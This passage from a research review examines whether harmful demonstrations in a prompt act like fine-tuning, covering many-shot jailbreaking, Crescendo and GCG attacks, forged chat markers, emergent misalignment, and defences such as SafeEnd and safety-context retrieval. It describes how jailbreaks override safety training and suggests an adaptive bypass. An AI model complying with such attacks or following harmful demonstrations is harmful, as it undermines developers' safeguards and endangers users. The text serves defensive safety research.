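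The strongest evidence for inference came from an intervention. The researchers took the model's activation at the last word of a sequence from one arrangement and inserted it while the model processed a sequence from the other. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the model's preference for the first arrangement. The model also favoured neighbours that had never appeared together in the second prompt, which copying from that prompt can't explain.

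Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The model needed more context to commit to the grid than to the ring, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues attribute to a prior against complex structures. But they compared only two arrangements, so any other difference between them could explain the result. Their measure of the distance between neighbouring words in the model's activations should also have fallen as the model learned the structure, but it rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828. They conclude that inference and copying operate together, but the experiment didn't test gradient descent.

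In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture in a transformer with 2.4 million weights. The model read pieces of several number sequences, each marked with a label, and had to continue one of them when its label appeared again. It used the label to predict the first value. For later values, it mostly ignored the label and inferred the sequence from the latest value and the context. The two abilities appeared at different times in training and used separate circuits. A smooth curve of accuracy against the number of demonstrations could therefore result from several mechanisms combined.

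## Do harmful examples in a prompt act like harmful training?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Attackers use many-shot jailbreaking to try to undo that training with a long run of demonstrations in which an assistant complies. Fine-tuning on such examples also weakens refusals, so the gradient-descent view suggests that the attack works in the same way. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) argues that processing $N$ harmful demonstrations has the same effect as SGD on the same $N$ examples, and that the prompted model is "structurally isomorphic" to one fine-tuned on them.

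This question applies the strong correspondence to safety. If the correspondence held, findings about harmful fine-tuning, such as its side effects and how to reverse it, should also apply to harmful prompts.

### A drift towards the harmless side

Chen and colleagues first ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts without demonstrations. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the activations varied most. They then put between 1 and 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful query and plotted the last token's activation on those two axes.

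With one demonstration, the activations clustered among those of harmful prompts, and the models refused. With 16, the activations formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. The clusters for 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations lay between these two, in order. Chen and colleagues conclude that each demonstration pushes the activation a little further in the same direction.

Some movement of this kind is likely under any theory, because the activation at the last token must differ depending on whether the model is about to comply or refuse. The projection also keeps only two dimensions out of thousands. Principal component analysis picks the directions in which the activations vary most, whether or not they relate to harmfulness, so the axes may partly reflect length or phrasing, and the test prompts got longer with every demonstration. Chen and colleagues did not run a control with the same number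 of harmless demonstrations, which would have shown how much of the drift came from length alone.

The position on the plot also predicts the model's behaviour poorly. Qwen's activations were entirely on the harmless side with 16 demonstrations, yet attacks with 32 succeeded only 22% of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Even with 256 demonstrations, the most tested, the rate was 39.5%.

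### From an identity to an equivalence

The first part of Chen and colleagues' two-part theoretical argument uses the rank-one weight updates of Dherin and colleagues, which exist for any context, harmful or not. These updates are gradient steps only on a loss constructed to fit them. Chen and colleagues need gradient steps on the model's error in predicting the harmful answers, but they do not derive either kind of step from the other.

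The borrowed updates also differ from SGD in form. There is one for each token instead of one for each demonstration, and in the version Chen and colleagues use, each update depends on the query and on all later tokens. An SGD step on a training example depends only on that example and the current weights.

The second part concerns activations. Let $Z(x;\theta)$ be the activation for query $x$ in a model with weights $\theta$, and let $g_N$ be the average gradient of the loss on the $N$ harmful demonstrations. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the weights, Chen and colleagues' formula for the activation $Z^*$ after the demonstrations amounts to

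$$Z^*=Z(x;\,\theta-\eta\,g_N)\approx Z(x;\theta)-\eta\,J(x)\,g_N$$

The first equality defines the activation after the demonstrations as the activation after a gradient step on them, which assumes the equivalence the argument was supposed to prove. The approximation that follows shows only that a small change in the weights changes the activations roughly in proportion, as it would in any smooth network.

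The approximation also needs a small step, and with small steps, different training algorithms can give nearly the same result. In the earlier example with a single weight, the results of the two orders of SGD differed only in their $\eta^2$ terms. Without those terms, both equal one full gradient step on the summed loss. An argument that drops these terms therefore can't show that a prompt acts like SGD in particular. It also can't show that two models are equivalent, because the comparison is approximate and covers only one activation for one query.

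The formula also averages the gradients, so its step doesn't grow with the number of similar demonstrations, and it doesn't predict the growing drift it was meant to explain. Chen and colleagues' formula for actual fine-tuning sums the gradients without dividing by $N$, so the two formulas match only if $\eta$ grows in proportion to $N$. The step with 256 demonstrations would then be 256 times as large as with one, making the small-step approximation least reliable for the longest prompts.

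In tests with 32 to 256 demonstrations, adding more did not always raise the attack's success rate. On Llama, the rate peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations, although Chen and colleagues' main comparison of defences lists the same figure under a 32-demonstration setting, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. The rate kept rising for Qwen, and with 256 demonstrations it reached 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. A peak doesn't refute the gradient-descent view, because gradient descent can overshoot, but it may also occur because a small model handles very long prompts poorly.

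### The missing comparison

The obvious test is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same harmful demonstrations and compare it with the prompted model. Chen and colleagues define the fine-tuned weights in their theory but don't train such a model in either the main experiments or the appendix. The comparison would show whether fine-tuning and prompting move a query's activation in the same direction and by similar amounts as $N$ grows. Like Dai and colleagues' similarity measures, it would need a baseline, such as a model prompted with harmless demonstrations.

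*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) used probes to find neurons that help separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Many of these neurons were less active after 600 updates of harmful fine-tuning. If harmful demonstrations in a prompt act like training, they should make the same neurons less active.

Similar success rates would not be enough to show that harmful examples in a prompt act like harmful training. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes three ways of removing refusals from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and deleting the internal feature that drives refusal. All three produced nearly the maximum score for harmful compliance, but supervised fine-tuning changed the models' other behaviour the most. Equally harmful models can therefore still differ considerably inside.

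Chen and colleagues also cite *COLD-Steer* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model by approximating how a gradient step on a few examples would change its activations. The method works well with few examples, which is evidence that a shift in the gradient direction can change behaviour, but not that demonstrations in an ordinary prompt cause that shift.

### Mixing harmless and harmful demonstrations

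Attacks usually contain only harmful demonstrations, which makes it hard to tell what the model learns from them. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) mixes harmful demonstrations with harmless ones, in which an assistant answers an ordinary question. It tests four open models on 1,404 harmful requests, with up to 128 demonstrations in the main comparison.

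When Dai and Patel replaced harmless demonstrations with harmful ones, keeping the total number fixed, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B generally complied more often. These three models therefore don't just learn that an assistant answers every question. GPT-OSS-20B resisted nearly all the prompts. When Dai and Patel instead kept the harmful demonstrations and added harmless ones, Llama and Gemma complied less often. In their fitted formula, 32 harmless demonstrations roughly halve the odds of compliance in both models. OLMo showed no significant change, and GPT-OSS became very slightly more compliant.

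A model that already answers harmless questions well has little to learn from harmless demonstrations, so their gradients should be small. If a prompt's effect were the sum of its demonstrations' gradients, adding harmless demonstrations to harmful ones would change little, as in OLMo. If the effect were the average, the harmless demonstrations would dilute the harmful ones, as in Llama and Gemma, but then a long prompt of only harmful demonstrations would have no more effect than a short one.

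Changes in the demonstrations' share of softmax attention can account for both effects. In the earlier illustration with eight other tokens, going from eight harmful demonstrations to 16 raises their share from 50% to 67%, and then adding 16 harmless ones lowers it to 40%. This explanation doesn't require the values that the layer averages to be gradients.

The order of the demonstrations also mattered. With 32 of each kind, putting the harmful ones last instead of first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Chen and colleagues' formula uses a plain average of the gradients, so order can't affect the result. SGD with large steps favours recent examples, because each step partly overwrites the earlier ones. The gradient view could therefore explain the order effect only if the steps were large, but the derivation depends on small steps.

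*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports that, in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, vulnerability depended mainly on the length of the context. Harmless questions and even meaningless filler text weakened the models' safety, while some prompts full of harmful answers failed as attacks. This seems to conflict with a theory in which the harm comes from gradients on harmful answers, but Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2024) that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety too. Dai and Patel provide better evidence on the effect of content because they varied it while holding the number of demonstrations fixed, though length may matter more in longer prompts.

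### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

Another way to compare prompting with training is by their side effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

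*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions for each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect answers but not after training on correct ones. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Further training on only 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

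In *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, Afonin and colleagues (2026) reported that narrow harmful demonstrations in a prompt led to misaligned answers on unrelated questions, without any change to the weights. They explain this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritize the context made the misalignment worse.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues measured the effect with just eight demonstrations of reckless advice on personal finance or extreme sports, or of false beliefs. They also presented the same harmful answers as documents for the model to consult. The table shows the share of answers to broad test questions that were coherent but misaligned.

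| Model | Subject of the examples | As demonstrations (%) | As documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finance | 30.6 | 0.6 |
| | Extreme sports | 32.3 | 0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| | False beliefs | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Finance | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| | False beliefs | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | Finance and false beliefs | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last row comes from a smaller screening test. The Gemini results are the most reliable, because Liu and colleagues repeated them with ten separate sets of eight examples and found a gap every time. The gap remained when they dropped every question related to money, physical risk, health or crime. Human raters who did not know which prompt had produced each answer found a gap of similar size.

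Fine-tuning and prompting can thus both turn narrow harmful examples into broad misalignment, which supports the analogy. But they don't do so in the same models. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on narrow bad advice and found that 27.7% of its answers were broadly misaligned. Liu and colleagues put eight finance demonstrations in the same model's prompt and found no misaligned answers. The two studies used different questions and judges, and a training run exposes the model to far more than eight demonstrations. But even with 128 demonstrations, Qwen2.5-72B gave no misaligned answers.

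The number of examples also has a different effect in a prompt than in training. In a test with one set of finance examples, Gemini's rate was 40.6% with two demonstrations, 39.7% with eight and 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. Liu and colleagues caution that the particular examples or the length of the prompt could explain the decline. Still, if demonstrations acted like small gradient steps, a few would not be expected to have a larger effect than many.

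### Behaviour to continue or evidence to consult

The documents in Liu and colleagues' experiment contained the harmful answers word for word, but not the users' questions or the conversation layout. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers presented the same eight finance answers to Gemini in eight ways.

| Presentation of the same answers | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5 |
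| Documents | 0.0 |
| Documents without a heading | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, described as negative examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, described as reports of other people's cases | 0.8 |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9 |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 52.3 |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0 |

It mattered whether the prompt presented the answers as behaviour to continue, but the question-and-answer layout made no difference on its own. The instruction to continue was not enough by itself. When Liu and colleagues applied it to safe answers of matching length, the rate was zero, compared with 54.3% for harmful ones.

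Models also differed in how much the location of the harmful examples affected them. In another test, Liu and colleagues placed harmful finance answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the output of a software tool, then told the model to continue the pattern. Gemini gave misaligned answers 52.4% of the time when the examples were in the assistant's turns and 44.8% when they were in the tool output. For Grok, the rates were 35.2% and 1.0%.

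One comparison kept the user's message identical, including the harmful answers and an instruction to continue them, but changed the system message, where a developer sets rules for the model. Without a system message, Gemini's rate was 53.3% for finance and 49.5% for sports. With one that marked the material as untrusted evidence, the rate was zero for both.

### Can a gradient account explain the framing?

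In the plain version of the gradient account, each harmful answer in the prompt contributes a gradient that makes similar answers more likely. The documents contain the same answers as the demonstrations, so they should have some of the same effect, but they had almost none. The instruction to continue contains no harmful answer, yet adding it to the documents raised the rate from zero to 68%.

A defender of the gradient-descent view could reply that the gradient also depends on the text before the answer. Training raises the probability of an answer given that text, so training on a harmful quotation teaches a model to produce harmful quotations, not to give harmful advice. Fine-tuning can be sensitive to this kind of framing. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

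Nadaf measured how much framing affects an actual gradient step. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf computed the first training step on insecure code and the first step on the same code presented as educational, then compared how strongly each would favour misaligned answers to 75 groups of unrelated questions. The step without the educational framing favoured misaligned answers more strongly in 69% of the groups, as the defender would expect.

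But the difference was small, only about 7% of the effect the two steps shared. A step on harmless chat favoured misaligned answers more than either of those steps did. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Framing had a weak effect on real gradient steps in this model, whereas it almost entirely determined the outcome in Gemini's prompts. The two results come from different models and different harmful examples, so a fair test would apply both prompting and training to one model that is susceptible to both.

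Fine-tuning can also teach a model behaviour that appears only with certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. With 20% insecure code, the models seemed well aligned on ordinary questions. When a system message asked for answers as a Python string, a format resembling the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. After training on the educational version of the code, GPT-4.1 also behaved badly when test prompts contained cues from that training.

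On this view, the documents do change the model, and the instruction to continue is the cue that reveals the change. This is coherent but hard to test, because the instruction refers to text in the prompt, and a fine-tuned model's prompt would no longer contain that text. A researcher would have to fine-tune a model on the harmful answers as documents, then look for another cue that brings out the same broad misalignment.

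The reply also leaves less for the gradient view to explain. If the same answers can have no effect or a very large one depending on a sentence elsewhere in the prompt, most of the explanation lies in how the model identifies what the examples are for. The hand-built gradient layers have no mechanism for doing this. The Bayesian account handles it more naturally, because reckless answers are evidence about whoever gave them, so they indicate how the assistant behaves only when they are presented as its own rather than quoted from another source.

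Prompting and fine-tuning may also reach similar behaviour by different routes. Wang and colleagues found an internal "toxic persona" feature that became more active in GPT-4o after training on bad advice. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Nadaf found similar directions in Qwen's activations before any harmful training, by comparing system messages that described the speaker as reckless with ones that described the speaker as cautious. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Adding them to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

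A prompt and a training run could both push a model in these directions, even if processing the prompt involves no gradient steps. We don't yet know whether the framing effect works this way. Liu and colleagues found a direction in GPT-OSS-20B's activations that tracked the combination of harmful content and an instruction to continue, but steering the model along it had no clearer effect on misalignment than steering along control directions.

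## Which defences does the view suggest, and do they work?

If harmful demonstrations act like training steps towards compliance, safe demonstrations, in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, should act like steps back towards refusal. A defender could then protect a model by adding text to its prompt, with no retraining. Chen and colleagues reason this way from the drift they observed in the activations of harmful queries. They expect the shifts that the harmful demonstrations and the safe one cause in the activation for query $x$ to add up:

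$$\Delta Z(x)\approx\Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x)+\Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

The direction in which safe demonstrations shift a model is easy to predict, but the size of the shift is not. Suppose an internal model has one weight, where $-1$ stands for refusal and $1$ for compliance. Each harmful demonstration moves the weight a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards $1$, and each safe one moves it the same fraction of the way towards $-1$, as SGD on the squared error would. With $\eta=0.05$, 32 harmful demonstrations move the weight from $-1$ to about 0.61, and a safe one at the end brings it back only to 0.53. With $\eta=0.8$, a safe demonstration at the end undoes the attack, moving the weight from about $1$ to $-0.6$. But with that $\eta$, a single harmful demonstration would move the weight from $-1$ to $0.6$, whereas real models usually still refuse after one.

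The simple version of the view therefore implies that a defender needs many safe demonstrations to counter a long attack. One safe demonstration could be enough only if refusals produced much larger gradients than harmful answers do.

### One refusal after the question

Chen and colleagues' defence, SafeEnd, inserts a single safe demonstration after the user's real question, just before the model starts its answer. In the demonstration, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant apologises and declines. The demonstration is the same for every model and attack.

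The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, measured with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. Crescendo is an attack that starts with a harmless conversation and gradually escalates it.

| Model | Many-shot, no defence (%) | Many-shot, SafeEnd (%) | Crescendo, no defence (%) | Crescendo, SafeEnd (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 4.2 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
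| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 3.5 | 48.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 57.0 | 0.0 |

The starting figure for Qwen is somewhat uncertain. The main comparison gives a rate of 39.5% with 32 harmful demonstrations, but a later test of longer attacks gives 22.0% with 32 and 39.5% with 256. SafeEnd's effect is large whichever figure is right. In the later test, SafeEnd kept the rate at or below about 4% for all four models, even with 256 harmful demonstrations.

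SafeEnd has small side effects. Llama's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and the extra text added about 0.05 seconds to the processing time for a prompt with 64 demonstrations. Llama's wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. MUSE, a defence that retrains the model, raised this figure to 28.0%, and many-shot attacks still succeeded 25.0% of the time. The largest side effect Chen and colleagues report for SafeEnd is on another set of harmless questions, where Qwen's refusals doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%.

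### Does SafeEnd's success support the theory?

Chen and colleagues argue that a single example of refusal has a strong effect because safety training teaches a model to map many different harmful requests to a narrow set of refusals. On their account, the example therefore produces a large, concentrated gradient, while harmful demonstrations produce diffuse ones. Chen and colleagues don't measure either kind of gradient.

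The formula also gives a reason to expect the opposite. It evaluates every gradient at the model's original weights, and the gradient of the usual loss shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct answer approaches one. A safety-trained model already refuses a question about bypassing security checks, so an example of that refusal should change it little. The gradient could be larger if the model gave the exact wording a low probability, or if earlier examples had already moved the model towards compliance. But the second case requires evaluating the gradient at the updated weights, which the formula doesn't allow.

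A more basic problem is that the safe example comes after the query, so the causal mask prevents it from affecting the activations of the query's own tokens. At those tokens, $\Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is exactly zero. In the hand-built regression layers, too, a demonstration placed after the query would have no effect on a masked query token. Taken literally, the theory behind SafeEnd therefore predicts that the example will have no effect in the position where it works best.

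The example can still influence the answer, because the answer's tokens come later and can attend to it. One could restate the theory in terms of the activation at the point where the answer begins, but that would be a different claim, and testing it would require measuring whether this activation moves back towards the region associated with refusal. Chen and colleagues plot the drift that harmful demonstrations cause, but not the drift with SafeEnd in use.

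They did test the position of the example, using Llama and 32 harmful demonstrations.

| Position of the safe example | Many-shot success (%) | Crescendo success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No safe example | 63.5 | 77.0 |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0 | 71.5 |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5 | 55.8 |
| After the query | 4.2 | 0.0 |

Chen and colleagues take this as support for placing the example where it can counteract the accumulated harm. But the average in their formula doesn't depend on order, and SGD steps large enough to give the last example more weight would also make very short attacks succeed.

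A simpler explanation is that language models often give extra weight to the text just before their answer. Dai and Patel found that harmful demonstrations were also more effective when they came last. The test also changes two things, because the example at the end is both the most recent one and the only one after the query. Placing it directly before the query would separate these effects. If most of the protection remained, the order of the demonstrations would explain it. If the protection disappeared, the effect would depend on putting an example between the query and the answer, which has no counterpart in training.

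Several other controls are missing. An unrelated example in the same place, such as a cooking question with a helpful answer, would show whether the refusal matters or whether any interruption disrupts the attack. Interruption alone could explain the result, because the judge checks only whether an answer is unsafe, so a response that did not address the harmful question would count as a success for the defence. The mathematics scores make this less likely, since they show that models still answer the user's question when it is harmless. A refusal without the question before it, or a plain instruction to answer safely, would show whether the defence needs a demonstration.

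Another defence suggests that it may not. Barracuda's *New AI hacking technique* (2024) describes a method from Anthropic's work on many-shot jailbreaking that places a written warning before and after the prompt. In one case this reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, about as large a drop as SafeEnd achieved on Llama. The warning contains no worked example, so it gives the model nothing to take a gradient step on in the theory's sense.

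SafeEnd's results on Crescendo also fit the theory poorly. Crescendo doesn't use a long run of harmful demonstrations, yet SafeEnd stopped it completely, while a few many-shot attacks still succeeded. If SafeEnd worked by cancelling the gradients of harmful demonstrations, it should do best against attacks that consist of them.

Despite this, SafeEnd is still a reasonable defence, and anyone running a model through an API could easily adopt it. A more practical worry is that the attackers in these tests did not adapt to it. An attacker who knows the fixed example could, for instance, tell the model to disregard any exchange that follows the question. Chen and colleagues suggest testing adaptive attackers in future work.

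### Other defences that use safe examples

The idea of defending a model with examples of refusal is older than the gradient explanation of many-shot attacks. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, proposed In-Context Defense, which puts one or two refusals at the start of the conversation. They justified it with a theory, close to the Bayesian account, that treats the model's output as a mixture of a harmful distribution, with weight $\lambda$, and a safe one, with weight $1-\lambda$. In this theory, demonstrations change the weights but not the distributions.

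To bring the risk within $\epsilon$ of that of the purely harmful distribution, it is enough to use

$$k\ge\frac{1}{\Delta}\Big(\ln 2+\ln\frac1\lambda+\ln\frac1\epsilon\Big)$$

harmful demonstrations, where $\Delta$ measures how clearly one answer distinguishes the two distributions. For safe demonstrations, $1-\lambda$ takes the place of $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda=0.001$, $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\Delta=\ln 2$, so that each demonstration doubles the odds. The formula then gives 16 harmful demonstrations but only six safe ones, because the model already favours the safe distribution. This asymmetry comes from the model's starting point and needs no special gradients. It applies to prompts with only one kind of demonstration, however, and if a prompt has both, each safe one should cancel roughly one harmful one.

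Wei and colleagues tested this contest on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with the defender's examples first and the attacker's after them.

| Safe examples | 1 harmful example (%) | 5 harmful examples (%) | 10 harmful examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 45 | 87 |
| 1 | 2 | 38 | 59 |
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 56 |

Against ten harmful examples, one safe example reduced the success rate from 87% to 59%. If the rate rises evenly between five and ten harmful examples, this equals removing about three of them. The second safe example offset less than half of a harmful one. The effect would not fall so steeply from the first safe example to the second if examples added equal gradient steps or equal pieces of evidence, but it would if repeated evidence were discounted. Wei and colleagues also mention that a defender could put the safe examples after the existing conversation, so they anticipated the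 general idea of SafeEnd's placement without any argument about gradients.

They also tested attackers who knew about the defence. GCG is an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a token string that makes it comply. When the search accounted for two safe examples in the prompt, the attack still succeeded 40% of the time on average across three open models, and 75% on Vicuna. The average without the defence was 65%. The same defence reduced Vicuna's rate from 60% to 4% against GCG strings prepared on other models. SafeEnd's low rates might also rise against attackers who know about it.

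A fixed set of refusals may have little to do with the attack the model faces. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a system that selects examples for each query. The system searches a store of about 50,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and puts the four closest matches at the start of the prompt. When a new kind of attack appears, the defender adds refusals of that attack to the store.

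In a pilot study on versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, four examples of refusing a given attack brought its average success rate below 10%. In a later test, the rate was higher, at 16.2% with four examples, compared with 55.9% without a defence. This may be partly because the later test covered only two attacks and omitted one based on translation, which rarely succeeded anyway. Two examples provided most of the benefit in the later test, lowering the rate to 18.5%.

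The system's developers also tested it against an attack with 50 harmful demonstrations. The rates below are averages over the three models.

| Defence | Examples it adds | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 45.4 |
| Self-Reminder | none, only an instruction to be safe | 21.3 |
| In-Context Defense | fixed refusals | 20.3 |
| Safety Context Retrieval | four refusals similar to the query | 7.4 |

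A reminder with no examples did about as well as fixed refusals, which again suggests that demonstrations are not essential. Retrieved refusals did much better, which fits both the kernel version of a gradient step and the less specific idea that attention picks out relevant text. The comparison is confounded, because Safety Context Retrieval also adds an instruction to answer safely and ethically. A fairer control would keep that instruction and draw the refusals at random from the same store.

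These results also show that the position of refusals isn't the only thing that matters. Safety Context Retrieval puts its refusals before the attack, yet it cut the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 34.5% to 0.5%. In the SafeEnd tests, one fixed refusal at the start of the prompt barely helped the same model. The two attacks used different demonstrations, but four relevant refusals with an instruction can evidently work in a position where one generic refusal barely helped. The defence also needs a second model to run the search, which used 29 gigabytes of memory and helped to raise the time for a standard test from 49 to 81 seconds.

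### Training and input cleaning

Defences can also change the model itself. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks with 8 to 65 demonstrations, in which the assistant complies with harmful requests or insults the user until the last question, when it responds properly. The others were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, which they included to preserve in-context learning. For the attacks, they trained the model only on the final, proper response.

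They combined this with input cleaning. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and an attacker can copy these markers to make invented answers look like the model's own. A company that hosts a model can strip the markers from the user's text, which forces the attacker to make up labels such as "(Assistant)". Half of the attacks in the training data used such invented labels.

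The table shows the share of answers that two AI judges rated appropriate, averaged over the judges. The attacks were the longest that fitted reliably in the model's 8,192-token context window, with 48 demonstrations in most cases and 28 for the third set of harmful questions.

| Attack | No defence (%) | Input cleaning (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 3.5 | 36.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
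| Harmful questions, set 1 | 55 | 99 | 98 | 97.5 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 78.5 | 100 | 96 | 99.5 |

Cleaning alone was enough for the harmful questions but not for the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery also tracked how quickly the probability of a harmful answer rose with the number of demonstrations. For the insults, cleaning left this rate unchanged, while fine-tuning reduced it almost to zero. For the harmful questions, cleaning reduced the rate and fine-tuning reduced it further, but more demonstrations still helped the attacker. From the remaining rate, they project that the attack would start to work again at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times as much text as this model can take, but a small part of a one-million-token window.

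These results differ from those of Anil and colleagues, whose safety training left the slope unchanged. In their tests, swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" also left the slope about the same, and seemed to make the attack more effective. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the success of their fine-tuning to the invented labels in the training data. They suspect that cleaning worked partly because a small model has trouble recognising unfamiliar labels, so cleaning might protect a larger model less. Their training attacks were also much longer than those of Anil and colleagues, which had at most ten demonstrations.

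Anil and colleagues warned that flattening the curve may damage ordinary in-context learning if many-shot attacks use the same circuits. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this by having the model turn a string of ones and zeros into the words "odds" and "evens", a task it could learn only from demonstrations. With up to 64 demonstrations, the fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, which is within the margin of error, and it refused fewer harmless requests.

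The one clear drawback appeared in long, harmless conversations. When the judges compared the two models' answers directly, they preferred the original's about 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change of style and expect more varied training data to reduce it.

So training can make a model resist harmful demonstrations while still learning from harmless ones. The gradient-descent view is compatible with this if, for instance, training changed the errors the model computes for harmful answers but not for others. But the model may equally have learned to recognise a many-shot attack and stop treating it as a pattern to continue. The shape of the curve is consistent with both explanations.

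An attempt to counter the attack by changing the model's activations directly was less successful. Ackerman and Panickssery added steering vectors meant to help the model tell the user's text from its own, but the vectors either were too weak to affect the attack or disrupted normal in-context learning along with it. This doesn't rule out the opposing shift that Chen and colleagues propose, because the vectors represented who was speaking, not refusal. But it does show that a shift strong enough to stop an attack can easily damage other abilities.

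### Robustness theory from regression models

Researchers can prove results about attacks and defences for transformers trained on regression. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied attackers who change some of the demonstrations to force a particular answer. They proved that an attacker can make a single trained layer of linear attention produce any answer by changing one demonstration.

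The earlier worked example shows why. Its demonstrations had inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with answers 2 and $-1$, and the query was $(1,1)$. One gradient step of size 1 predicts $\frac12(2-1)=0.5$. An attacker who wants the prediction to be 100 can change the second answer to 198, because $\frac12(2+198)=100$. The gradient step has no mechanism for detecting and discarding outliers such as 198, and neither does least squares.

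This vulnerability follows from the gradient-descent view, but the attack doesn't carry over directly to language models, because it relies on numbers of unlimited size and text comes from a fixed vocabulary. Anwar and colleagues tried it on larger transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, trained on the same regression tasks. Demonstrations designed to make a single gradient step produce the attacker's chosen answer caused large errors in these models, but did not produce that answer. The researchers conclude that these models don't use one step of gradient descent. Attacks also transferred poorly between larger models that differed only in their random starting weights, so a defence designed around one algorithm might not protect every model.

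Their findings on defences are more encouraging. The larger models were also vulnerable to attacks designed for them, but training on prompts with altered demonstrations made them much more robust. Training against attacks on three demonstrations also protected them considerably against attacks on seven. Fine-tuning an existing model worked about as well as training on attacks from the start. The loss of accuracy on clean prompts ranged from very small to moderate.

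Longer prompts helped when the attacker could change a fixed number of demonstrations, but not a fixed proportion of them. Many-shot jailbreaking is the worst case in terms of proportion, because the attacker writes nearly all of the demonstrations.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, used the same kind of layer to ask how long the attacks in training need to be. In their regression problem, the attacker slightly alters the inputs of the last $M$ demonstrations. They proved a bound on the trained model's error under attack that depends on

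$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{attack}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

Here $M_{\text{train}}$ is the value of $M$ during training, and $M_{\text{attack}}$ is its value in the attack the model later faces. Training on attacks of length 10 should therefore be enough, up to a constant factor, to defend against attacks of length 100.

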